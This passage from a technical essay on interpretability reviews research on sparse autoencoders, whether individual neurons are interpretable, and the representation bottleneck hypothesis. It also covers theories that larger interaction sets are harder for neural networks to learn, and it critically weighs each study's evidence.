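Sheppard and colleagues find signs of both fractured and unified representations in newer models. As a sign of fracture, they cite 2026 work by Dong and others in which GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions when the prompt changed in ways that did not affect its meaning. As a sign of unified representations, several groups have found that language models represent counts, colours and days of the week in simple geometric shapes. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of topics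 that are common in the training data and fractured ones of rare topics.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Arithmetic is a good test because a network could have learned a short, exact procedure for it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* looked for the neurons that matter most when a language model does sums, and classified them by when they are active and which answers they promote. One neuron in layer 30 fits two rules, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results between 4 and 6. The answers it promotes most strongly are "5", "005" and "05". The model reaches the right answer because many such neurons promote overlapping sets of answers that include it, although none of them computes the sum.

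Kumar and colleagues list similar findings. When the language model Claude added 36 and 59, it relied partly on a rough rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. A network trained on Othello had a rule that marked B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. A person would learn one rule about captured lines of discs and apply it everywhere on the board.

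But the Othello rule is discrete. It has three conditions that must all hold, as in an AND interaction. A bag of such rules is evidence against the textbook procedure and against the kind of system Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, where one rule covers every case of the same form. To show that the network has no discrete parts, researchers would have to show that the rules have no clear conditions, or that there are so many rules that listing them is no easier than listing the answers.

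The finding concerns how a model computes an answer, whereas McCoy and colleagues studied how its vectors represent the problem. A network could store "7 in first place" in a perfectly symbolic way and then work out the answer by rules of thumb. The storage may not be fully symbolic either, since arithmetic was the only domain in which their formula for GPT-OSS failed on unseen pairings.

A weakness of describing heuristics neuron by neuron is that almost any neuron will fit some rule. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) avoids this by starting from the task. It tested several candidate explanations of how a model might compare two quantities, including the correct rule. For each one, it checked how well the explanation predicted the model's answers and whether changing the model's internal vectors altered those answers as the explanation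 would predict. The heuristics' success is stronger evidence because these tests could have favored the correct rule instead.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders seem to provide a vocabulary of concepts that nobody chose in advance, which sceptics say is missing, but some of the evidence for this looks much the same when the network has learned nothing.

Researchers often score an autoencoder's features automatically. A language model describes each feature based on texts that activate it, and the score depends on how well the description predicts which other texts will activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied such measures to autoencoders for trained language models and for models with random weights. The average scores were often too similar to distinguish the two.

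A random network still turns the same word into related numbers each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a "baseball" feature that reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. A high average score therefore isn't evidence of learned concepts. Trained networks may still have them, and some of their features clearly do come from learning. Steering is a better test. Adding a group of features made Mistral-7B far more likely to name a month. This experiment couldn't work on a random network, because its output is gibberish.

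Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, raise a different problem. If a network has a definite set of basic concepts, a good autoencoder should find all of them, and the features it finds should not split into simpler ones. When the researchers moved features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one, some improved the smaller one's reconstruction of the network's vectors, so it had missed something. They also trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another, and many features turned out to be combinations. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany".

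So the number of concepts one finds depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing a size that suits the task. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports further hidden problems, in which single features mix several meanings and different features duplicate each other. It also cites a paper whose title, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, suggests that the method does not find a unique set of concepts. Confidence in the method had already fallen by then. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind made it a lower priority in March 2025.

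How much this weakens the case for symbolic concepts depends on what one expects of them. The Einstein result does not weaken it on its own, and arguably supports it, because Fodor and Pylyshyn required complex symbols to contain simpler ones. Dictionaries also differ in how finely they divide meanings, and nobody concludes that there are no words. The case would be much weaker if there were several equally good vocabularies and no feature in one could be built from features in another.

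### Features that are not single directions

Standard sparse autoencoders give each concept a single direction, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) disputes that assumption. It searched language models for features that need two or more dimensions, building on earlier hints of circular representations.

A circle can be a useful way to represent the days of the week because it keeps Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line would put them at opposite ends. "Three days later" is also the same turn from any starting point. A day's position on the circle takes two numbers to specify, and neither means anything alone. An autoencoder with one direction per feature might represent the circle as seven separate features and lose their cyclic order.

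The circular arrangement of the days of the week is good evidence against one theory of how networks store concepts, but little evidence against the idea that they have them. The seven points on the circle are still discrete items, and the circle adds an order to them. Colours and quantities support the sceptic better, because the values in between also mean something. One could test the difference by moving a vector gradually from one item to the next and watching the output. If the output switched abruptly from Monday to Tuesday, the days would be working as symbols even though the space containing them is smooth. With colours, the output would probably change gradually, and a list of colour symbols would then describe the network only roughly.

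### The claim that neurons are already clean

The sceptical case also depends on the belief that individual neurons are too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, attacked this belief in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish the older view, whose best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained such cases by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones.

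Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. He retrained the old classifier with some modern changes to its architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Neurons in smaller versions also represented related things, but in broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars where a larger one had many for different kinds of car.

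For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain 2% to 4%. He argues that apparent mixtures usually develop as one job expands. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

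Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds. Others are less persuaded. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

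Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide some independent support. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, but both answers contain "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represented things related to it.

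Even if most neurons are easy to label, the explanation of an output may still be very long. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons are sparse in a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Keeping only the strongest neurons in the chosen experts, about 8% of them, increased the model's prediction error by 2.9%.

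inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same increase in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the models themselves grew much faster than the share fell, so the number of neurons needed for a single token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A list of 286,000 neurons is not a short explanation of anything, however clear their labels. Interactions among ten words need only about 100 numbers, though they leave out how the network computes its answer.

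The choice of test material also matters, because neurons that look easy to interpret on ordinary text may not be in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that much of the original reason for studying a model's internals was to anticipate strange behaviour in such situations.

The debate about clean neurons is mainly about entanglement and barely addresses fracture. A network could have one perfectly legible neuron for counting apples and another for counting bricks, and labelling neurons one at a time would never reveal that both do the same job.

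### Symbolic in some domains, graded in others

Few people would now defend either extreme for every task. McCoy and colleagues tested only fully systematic tasks, so their results allow for a mixed position, in which networks use something close to symbols where exact rules apply and graded representations elsewhere. Symbols are suited to making a sentence passive, but probably not to judging how rude it sounds, because rudeness comes in degrees and depends on many weak cues.

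The mixed position differs slightly from limitivism. About one in ten of McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS failed, and they take this as a sign that the model is only approximately symbolic, as limitivists expect. Under the mixed position, the approximation should also be better in some domains than in others. One could test this by repeating their experiments on tasks ranging from strict rules to loose judgement. The formula should fit steadily worse as the tasks depend more on judgement.

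The flexibility of the formula complicates that test. McCoy and colleagues point out that a tensor product representation can hold a blend, such as a role that is mostly one filler and partly another. Smolensky and others have developed this into a theory of gradient symbols, which might cover much of ordinary language. But the more blending researchers allow, the easier it becomes to fit the formula to a network that has no symbols.

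Another possibility is that the deciding factor is how much varied data the network has seen, rather than the subject matter. Sheppard and colleagues' suggestion about common and rare topics supports this possibility, as does Li and Webb's finding that small networks developed variables only when their training examples were varied enough. McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, an early program that gave each word a vector, in a thought experiment. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", came out close to "queen". If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, its vector would have been arbitrary, regardless of the pattern among the other words.

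Arithmetic in base 9 is as systematic as arithmetic in base 10 but much rarer in text, so it separates the effect of systematicity from the effect of coverage in the training text. If systematic domains were enough to produce symbols, a model that could add in base 10 should also manage base 9. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others in which language models did much worse on unfamiliar variants of this kind. Those models are now old, and the study tested only their answers, but the result fits the view that coverage matters more than subject.

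## The representation bottleneck hypothesis

Varied training data may determine whether a network forms concepts about a subject at all. Supporters of the representation bottleneck hypothesis hold that the way training works, rather than the subject, determines which combinations of inputs a network learns. They say networks easily learn interactions between pairs of inputs in small and large contexts, but have difficulty learning them in medium-sized ones.

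### The U-shaped curve

The evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who in 2021 measured J⁽ᵐ⁾, the normalised strength of pair interactions at context size m. J⁽ᵐ⁾ usually formed a U-shaped curve when plotted against m, with strong interactions at context sizes below 0.1n or above 0.9n and weak ones around 0.5n. In a photograph divided into 200 patches, two patches would therefore interact strongly when fewer than 20 or more than 180 others were visible, and weakly when about 100 were.

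The 2021 paper covered convolutional networks, which scan an image through small windows, and simple networks for tabular data. In 2025, Deng and colleagues called the pattern "universal" and reported it in three more kinds of network:

| Kind of network | Networks | Data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | AlexNet, VGG-16, four ResNets; GoogLeNet added in 2025 | photographs (CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet) |
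| Tabular | multilayer perceptrons with five and eight layers | census incomes, television adverts |
| Vision transformers (2025) | ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT, Swin | photographs (Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet) |
| 3D point clouds (2025) | PointNet, PointNet++, PointConv, DGCNN, GCNN | 3D shapes (ModelNet10, ShapeNet) |
| Language (2025) | BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, ALBERT | film reviews, news topics, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences |

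This is a wide range, but the four language models date from 2019 or earlier and were used to label short texts. The list includes no large models that generate text.

Each image curve in the 2021 paper comes from 50 correctly classified images, with 200 pairs of patches per image and 100 random contexts for each pair at each of 13 context sizes. When Deng and colleagues repeated the sampling, the results differed by less than 10% on average. They only paired patches that were within two patches of each other, because networks tend to have stronger interactions between neighbours. The curves might therefore look different for patches that are farther apart.

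The two arms of the U are not always equally high. Large contexts mattered more for the tabular data than for photographs, perhaps because classifying a person's income depends on many variables at once. In the 2025 experiments, the U appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and hardly changed afterwards, so Deng and colleagues consider it a property of how networks learn rather than something that develops as training finishes.

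### The comparison with human vision

In 2021, Deng and colleagues also took the curve as evidence of a "cognition gap" between networks and people. They argue that a person who sees only 5% of the patches in a photograph of a horse can make out almost nothing, while a person who sees 90% has already recognised the horse and learns little from further patches. People therefore learn most from additional patches in the middle range, where a network's interactions are weakest. Their slides for the paper's 2022 conference presentation make the same contrast.

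They did not test any people. They argue from common experience and an illustration, although they state in their list of contributions that the study "clearly proves" the difference.

The argument also compares how much information an extra patch gives people with how strongly two patches interact in a network. That interaction is zero if the patches contribute independently, however informative each one is. A fair comparison would require showing people and networks the same masked photographs and calculating pair interactions from the answers of both. The 2025 paper's list of contributions no longer mentions human vision.

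### The explanation from gradient descent

The 2021 paper includes a theorem meant to explain the U. Pair interactions and individual effects add up to the output score, so each gradient descent update to the network's weights splits into matching parts, including one for each pair at each context size. Deng and colleagues treat the typical size of a part as a measure of how strongly the network learns the corresponding interaction.

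Two things determine this size. One is the interaction's weight in the output score, which falls as m grows. The other is the number of contexts that the interaction averages over. There are C(n − 2, m) of them, the number of ways to choose m variables from the remaining n − 2. Each of these contexts pulls the network's weights in its own direction. If the pulls are independent and equally variable, and have an average of zero, then averaging k of them divides their typical size by √k. The same rule explains why the share of heads in 100 coin tosses is usually much closer to one half than the share in four. Together, the two factors make the learning strength proportional to

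F⁽ᵐ⁾ = [(n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1))] / √C(n − 2, m).

The census data has 12 variables, so n = 12. Setting the strength in an empty context to 1 gives these values:

| Context size m | Number of contexts | Relative learning strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.287 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.091 |

When none or all of the other variables are visible, there is only one possible context, so nothing cancels out. When five of the ten are visible, there are 252 contexts, and most of their effects cancel out.

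The predicted U is very lopsided. Its right-hand end reaches only 0.091 because the weight of the interaction has fallen to an eleventh of its starting value. The theorem therefore predicts that small contexts are much easier to learn than all others, and that the largest are only somewhat easier than medium-sized ones.

For photographs, the formula fails if n is the actual number of patches. With n = 200, it predicts a learning strength more than 10²⁹ times weaker for medium-sized contexts than for an empty one, a far deeper dip than in any measured curve. Deng and colleagues therefore use a smaller n, arguing that a network's features are redundant and its effective number of dimensions is lower. The predicted and measured curves then look alike, but the paper does not derive the smaller n from the network.

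Deng and colleagues checked the theorem's assumption that the pulls average zero. They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet and examined the first layer's gradients along the five directions in which they varied most. The averages were all close to zero, but the pulls varied more in larger contexts. After 40 passes through the data, their standard deviation along the main direction was 0.40 in small contexts, 0.87 in medium ones and 1.55 in large ones. Deng and colleagues consider this difference negligible compared with the effect of the number of contexts. If anything, it supports their argument, because it would raise the right-hand end of the curve. They report no check of independence, which is a strong assumption for contexts that share many of their variables. Averaging would also shrink any quantity that varies in sign, even if the network had no trouble learning it.

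In the 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues explain the same mathematics more intuitively. They call the number of possible contexts "contextual variability" and illustrate it with two patches on a bird's head. When nearly all the other patches are masked, or nearly all are visible, the head's surroundings are much the same each time. When half the patches are visible, the head might appear with the tail, with part of the body or with only background, and what the network learns in one case may conflict with what it learns in another.

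### Training networks to use chosen context sizes

If ordinary training produces the bottleneck, a different kind of training should be able to remove it. Deng and colleagues designed two extra training losses to test this. A loss is a number that training is designed to reduce, such as a measure of the network's errors.

Both losses mask the same input twice. In the first version a fraction r₁ of the variables is visible, and in the second a larger fraction r₂, which includes all of those in the first. The network's scores for the two versions give

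Δu = v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁),

where S₁ and S₂ are the two sets of visible variables. Suppose that an image has 100 patches, that r₁ is 0.3 and r₂ is 0.7, and that each visible patch simply adds 0.1 to the score. The scores are then 3 and 7, and Δu is 7 − (7/3) × 3 = 0. The subtraction removes whatever the patches contribute individually, so only interactions are left. A second theorem shows how much each context size contributes to Δu. The contribution peaks near r₁n and falls to zero near r₂n.

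The encouraging loss trains the network to identify the right category from Δu alone, which forces it to put useful information into those interactions. The suppressing loss trains it to give every category the same probability from Δu alone, which makes the interactions useless for classification. Adding either loss to the ordinary one, with an adjustable strength, makes training take about three times as long.

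The losses targeted interactions more precisely than the theorem predicts. Δu includes interactions at every context size up to r₂n, but in practice the losses mainly changed those between r₁n and r₂n. Encouraging the range from 0.3n to 0.7n turned the U-shaped curve into a hump, and Deng and colleagues produced a curve with two peaks by using two encouraging losses at once. The bottleneck is therefore at most a tendency of ordinary training, rather than a limit on what these networks can represent. The practical question is whether leaving it uncorrected has any disadvantage.

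### Accuracy, structure and attacks

To answer that question, Deng and colleagues trained networks of four types. One had ordinary training. For the second they suppressed context sizes above 0.7n, for the third they encouraged those from 0.3n to 0.7n, and for the fourth they suppressed those below 0.5n. The table shows the percentage of test images that each type classified correctly:

| Emphasis in training | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet |
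| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 90.50 | 88.52 | 56.00 |
| Small contexts | 89.99 | 86.97 | 58.68 |
| Middle contexts | 90.29 | 86.65 | 53.88 |
| Large contexts | 90.84 | 88.68 | 56.12 |

For VGG-16, the differences are less than one percentage point. Deng and colleagues conclude that a network does not need interactions of any particular context size to classify well, and that middle contexts "could also provide discriminative information". AlexNet's results vary more, by almost five points on Tiny-ImageNet. The middle-context network was not the most accurate in any of the six combinations of network and dataset they tried, and removing the bottleneck did not make the networks better at their task.

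Context size did change how the networks performed the task. Deng and colleagues masked photographs in two ways: hiding patches at random, which breaks up the object's shape, or hiding only the edges, which leaves the centre whole. The large-context networks did much better with the centre intact, so they seem to rely on overall structure. The small-context networks did about equally well with both, and better with random masking on Tiny-ImageNet. They apparently treat an image more as a collection of local details. Random masking also leaves more varied parts of a picture visible than a single central block does, which may explain why the small-context networks sometimes did better with it.

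The largest differences appeared under adversarial attack, in which an attacker makes limited changes to an input to cause a mistake. When five-layer networks classified people's incomes from the census data, the attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 38.22% and the large-context network's to 7.31%. With eight layers, the figures were 39.33% and 2.02%. On the television advert data, the gap was only about five percentage points.

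Small-context networks resisted attack slightly better than ordinary ones, with 42.40% accuracy under attack for the five-layer network on the census data. The middle-context network reached only 15.93%. Deng and colleagues correctly describe it as lying between the extremes, but it was far more fragile than a network with the usual bottleneck. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because they weighted the losses ten times as heavily for the small and middle contexts as for the large ones. Even so, these results give no reason to think that strengthening middle-context interactions is an improvement in itself.

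### Fitting and generalisation

The 2025 paper adds a comparison of how well networks fit their training data and how well they generalise to new data. Deng and colleagues measured fit by the final loss on the training data, and generalisation by how much higher the loss was on test data. Lower is better for both:

| Emphasis in training | AlexNet, CIFAR-10: training loss | Gap | VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet: training loss | Gap |
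| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small contexts | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.226 | 1.75 |
| None (ordinary training) | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.006 | 2.98 |
| Large contexts | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.011 | 3.35 |

Small-context networks fitted the training data less closely and had the smallest gap, while large-context networks had the largest. The presence of an extra loss can't fully explain this, even though any extra loss might make a network fit less closely. Both types of network had the same suppressing loss, applied to different context sizes, yet the gap shrank in small-context networks and grew in large-context ones.

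Deng and colleagues also conclude that large-context networks fit best. The tabular data support this, since large-context networks reached almost 100% accuracy in training while their loss on new data rose. The results on images do not support it, because the large-context network only matched the ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and did slightly worse on Tiny-ImageNet. The table of losses for photographs leaves out the middle-context networks.

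Despite these differences, test accuracy was similar across the types. Deng and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which large contexts help a network fit the training data and small ones help it generalise. They now suggest that ordinary networks work well because they combine the two. This is a considerable change of emphasis from 2021, when they treated networks' weak encoding of interactions in medium-sized contexts mainly as a shortcoming relative to people.

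### Graph networks with a different curve

In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the measure to a new kind of network, whose input is a set of nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule, and the connections between them. They used EGNN, which connected each node to its eight nearest neighbours, and Molformer, which connected every node to every other.

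The curves were often not U-shaped. After the networks learned to predict chemical properties of small molecules, EGNN's interactions were strongest at context sizes between about half and four fifths of the molecule, and Molformer's grew most at middle context sizes. The strongest interactions were in larger contexts for simulated physical systems and in small contexts for the movements of atoms within molecules.

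Wu and colleagues suggest that intermediate context sizes matter in chemistry because molecules get many of their properties from functional groups, small clusters of atoms that act together. The way the graph was built may also explain the result. On one set of molecules, EGNN's curve peaked at nine atoms, the size of a group made up of an atom and its eight nearest neighbours. Wu and colleagues argue that EGNN has trouble learning interactions at context sizes far from the number of neighbours they chose. But Molformer doesn't use a chosen number of neighbours and also moved towards intermediate sizes, so chemistry probably accounts for part of the effect.

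These results are evidence that the U-shaped curve is not universal, at least outside the kinds of network in the 2025 paper. They also led Wu and colleagues to redefine a bottleneck as any difference between a network's curve and that of the best possible network for the task, whatever its shape. This definition suits tasks that need different ranges of interaction, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows the best possible network's curve in advance. Their method, ISGR, instead tracks which context size changes most during training and adjusts the graph's connections to suit it. They report that it improved predictions more than earlier ways of rewiring graphs.

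Wu and colleagues also compared trained networks with networks whose weights were still random. Training changed the curves of graph networks considerably but rarely changed those of convolutional networks, so the convolutional networks' curves must depend a good deal on something other than what the networks learned.

### Designing networks for the middle

The hypothesis suggested that if networks neglect middle contexts, strengthening those contexts might make image classifiers more accurate. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to pre-training, the stage in which a network learns from images without labels. Masked image modelling hides many of an image's patches and trains the network to fill them in.

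They found that this kind of pre-training strengthened interactions of order 0.05n to 0.5n in a vision transformer and 0.1n to 0.55n in a ResNet-50. They attribute this to the masking, which usually hides 60% or 70% of the patches, so the network must learn how patches relate when only a moderate number are visible. This fits the hypothesis, since training on middle contexts improved what the network learned about them. The result may also reflect the network's earlier exposure to masked images, because researchers calculate J⁽ᵐ⁾ from similar ones.

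Their own method, A²MIM, tries to strengthen middle-order interactions further. It fills the hidden patches with the image's average colour and marks them as missing only at an intermediate layer, after the early layers have picked out simple details. It also adds a loss that compares the spatial frequencies of the reconstruction and the original, giving more weight to the frequencies the network reconstructs poorly.

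A²MIM builds on a simpler method, SimMIM. It raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from SimMIM's 83.8% to 84.2%, and ResNet-50's from 79.9% to 80.4%. SparK, a rival method that handles masked images with a special form of convolution, did better on all seven convolutional networks in the comparison. So A²MIM is useful for both types of network, but strengthening middle-order interactions is clearly not the only way to get such gains, and perhaps not the main one.

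Siyuan Li, the first author of that paper, also led work on *MogaNet* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a network designed for the same purpose. The team measured the curves of existing image classifiers and found a weak middle even in SLaK, a convolutional network with large windows of 51 by 51 points. MogaNet instead uses three window sizes side by side, intended for small, middle and large contexts. The larger windows skip points, so they cover more of the image with little extra computation. Half of the network's channels, which are parallel streams of features, go to the largest windows, three eighths to the middle ones and one eighth to the smallest. A gate then controls how much of each feature passes through.

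MogaNet did have stronger interactions in middle contexts than the network it was based on. Its small version classified 83.4% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 82.1% for ConvNeXt-T, an established convolutional network of similar size. To find out where the improvement came from, Li and colleagues removed one component at a time:

| Version of the network | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
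| Complete MogaNet-S | 83.4% |
| Without the three window sizes | 83.1% |
| Without the component that redistributes information between channels | 82.9% |
| Without the windows and the gate | 82.7% |
| Starting design, without any of the new components | 82.2% |

The three window sizes account for only 0.3 percentage points of the gain. The other components also strengthened the middle of the curve, so Li and colleagues can still attribute the whole gain to that strengthening, but those components changed much else about the network. Window size also corresponds only loosely to context size. A window's width is a distance across the image, whereas context size is the number of visible patches, wherever they are. An interaction between two distant patches with everything else masked would need a wide window but has a small context.

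Li and colleagues describe middle-context interactions as "empirically proved more discriminative" and cite the 2021 bottleneck paper, but the accuracies in that paper do not show this. When Deng and colleagues strengthened these interactions directly, without changing the network's design, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Their experiment is the better test of whether the interactions help, because it changed fewer other things.

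The stronger claim has nevertheless spread. In *Spatio-Temporal Multi-Order Interaction for Video Recognition*, Nguetche, Hollard and colleagues (2026) treat the bottleneck as formally established and claim that mid-sized contexts hold the most useful information for recognising actions. Running, for example, involves arms and legs moving together over several frames, which a single patch cannot show and a view of the whole scene may obscure. Their network, VideoMogaNet, applies MogaNet's three ranges to time, with separate windows for changes between neighbouring frames, movements over several frames and longer stretches of video. It matches or beats leading networks on several video datasets while using much less computation for temporal processing. Much of that saving comes from processing each channel separately, which is unrelated to context size.

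## The rival view that learning gets harder as concepts get larger

Huiqi Deng and Qihan Ren worked on both bottleneck papers and also helped develop the rival account, in which every extra variable makes an AND interaction harder to learn. The U-shaped curve rises again in large contexts, but the rival account predicts no recovery for large sets of interacting variables. Both can be true because context size and set size are different measures.

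### Why noise disturbs large sets

The argument starts from variation in the data. No two photographs of motorbikes, for example, show exactly the same wheel or light. An interaction among nine parts has more parts that can vary than an interaction between two, such as a wheel and a light.

In 2023, Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, derived a formula for this. They represented natural variation, such as a change in an object's shape or angle, by adding random noise to every variable. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and τ the distance between a variable's value and its baseline value. In the simplest case, an interaction's effect is proportional to a product with one factor for each variable in the set. Noise makes each factor vary around 1 with a standard deviation of σ/τ. Because the factors multiply, their variations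 compound, and the variance of the product is

(1 + (σ/τ)²)^|S| − 1.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, connected this variance to learning. They treated the network's output as a weighted sum of interactions and asked which weights would fit noisy data best. The answer is that each interaction's weight should be proportional to its average activation divided by its variance, so unsteady interactions get little weight. If σ is half of τ, the two results together give these values:

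| Set size | Variance | Learned strength, relative to a single variable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 8.31 | 0.03 |

Both papers describe the growth in variance as exponential, but its steepness depends on the amount of noise. If σ is only a tenth of τ, the variance rises almost linearly, from 0.01 for one variable to about 0.105 for ten. Large sets are still harder to learn in this case.

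The result about weights also assumes that different interactions turn on and off independently, on the grounds that two sets usually have little overlap. This is doubtful for the inputs the group studies. With ten variables, any two sets of six must share at least two members, and {green, hand} is contained in {a, green, hand}.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on eight networks, six for photographs and two for tabular data. They added slight noise to the training inputs and measured how much each interaction's effect changed. The variance of the effects grew roughly exponentially with set size. Small sets also had more consistent effects across inputs of the same category. To measure learning speed, Liu and colleagues compared the effects after each epoch, or pass through the training data, with those in the finished network. The effects of small sets approached their final values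 first.

The way AND effects are calculated could also explain these measurements. If the scores contain independent errors, each variable added to a set doubles the variance those errors cause in its AND effect. Large sets would then look unstable and slow to settle even in a network that learned sets of every size equally well. The experiments show that the effects of large sets are less stable, but not how much of this comes from the network and how much from the calculation.

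Difficulty in this sense also differs from difficulty for people. Liu and colleagues give the example of a large ball and a small one, which a person recognises equally easily. For a network whose variables are pixels, the large ball is a much larger set of pixels, because the network has to check that they all have the same colour.

### Noise in the weights

If noise makes large sets hard to learn, a network with more noise should encode fewer of them. Bayesian neural networks are good for testing this because noise is part of their design. To make a prediction, such a network draws all its weights several times from bell-shaped probability distributions, runs with each draw, and averages the resulting probabilities.

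Bayesian networks have noise in their weights rather than their inputs, so Ren and colleagues first had to connect the two kinds of noise. They built an ordinary network from the average weights of each Bayesian one, then added noise to its inputs and early layers to make its activations vary in the same way. The four networks they tested matched closely, scoring between 0.06 and 0.16 on a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, where zero is perfect. A simple bell curve fitted to the activations scored between 4.5 and 21.4. The formula for noisy inputs should therefore apply to Bayesian networks too, at least approximately.

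They then compared Bayesian and ordinary networks in three ways:

- They took a trained Bayesian network and removed the noise by fixing each weight at its average.
- They took a trained ordinary network and added noise to its weights.
- They trained one network of each kind separately and compared them when both had the same accuracy on the training data.

In every comparison, large sets had much weaker interactions in the Bayesian network. The third comparison is the most relevant to learning, because in the first two the researchers added or removed noise after training. Even there, averaging may explain part of the difference. Ren and colleagues calculated each Bayesian score from the average probability of ten networks, and averaging removes some of the random errors that inflate the effects of large sets.

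They say that Bayesian networks avoid large sets but can encode them when a task requires it, because training can reduce the spread of the relevant weights. Their proof covers only the most common kind of Bayesian network, in which each weight varies independently of the others.

### Two phases of training

Ordinary networks have fixed weights, but those weights are random before training, so one can think of training as gradually removing noise. The same argument then predicts that a network will learn small interactions before larger ones.

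Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed roughly this in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN*. They tracked the salient interactions of seven networks trained on six datasets of images, text and 3D objects. Before training, most of the interaction strength was in medium-sized interactions. In the first phase, medium and large interactions shrank, leaving almost only small ones. In the second phase, the networks learned gradually larger interactions.

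Random scores also produce the starting pattern, so concepts aren't needed to explain it. Ten variables form ten sets of size one, 252 of size five and one of size ten. When the scores are random, the typical effect of a set also grows with its size. Multiplying the number of sets by the typical effect gives a total that peaks at size six and falls on both sides.

The second phase coincided with overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training data that do not hold for new data. The gap between training and test loss stayed small throughout the first phase and widened quickly soon after the second began. But test accuracy was still rising at that point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that networks learn both useful and useless interactions in the second phase, so stopping training as soon as larger interactions appear would be a mistake.

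Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, tried to derive the two phases mathematically. They take the finished network's interactions as the target and ask how closely a network could match them if its own interactions were noisy. They assume that the noise on an interaction among |S| variables has variance 2^|S|σ², which doubles with each extra variable, and that σ² falls during training.

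A simplified version shows how this works. In the full solution, the strength of one set depends on the others because sets overlap. If one ignores the overlap, an interaction of size k reaches this fraction of its final strength:

1 / (1 + 4ᵏσ²).

One factor of 2ᵏ comes from the noise. The other comes from the fact that all k variables are visible together in only one out of every 2ᵏ masked inputs, so larger interactions have less influence on the fit. The table shows the fraction at three levels of noise:

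| Noise σ² | Size 1 | Size 3 | Size 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 71% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 94% | 20% |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 99.9% | 96% |

With a lot of noise, only single variables have much strength. As the noise falls, trios gain strength first, then sets of six. At zero noise, every interaction has its final strength. This accounts for the second phase. Ren and colleagues explain the first phase as the time the network needs to lose its random starting interactions and reach the state shown in the top row of the table.

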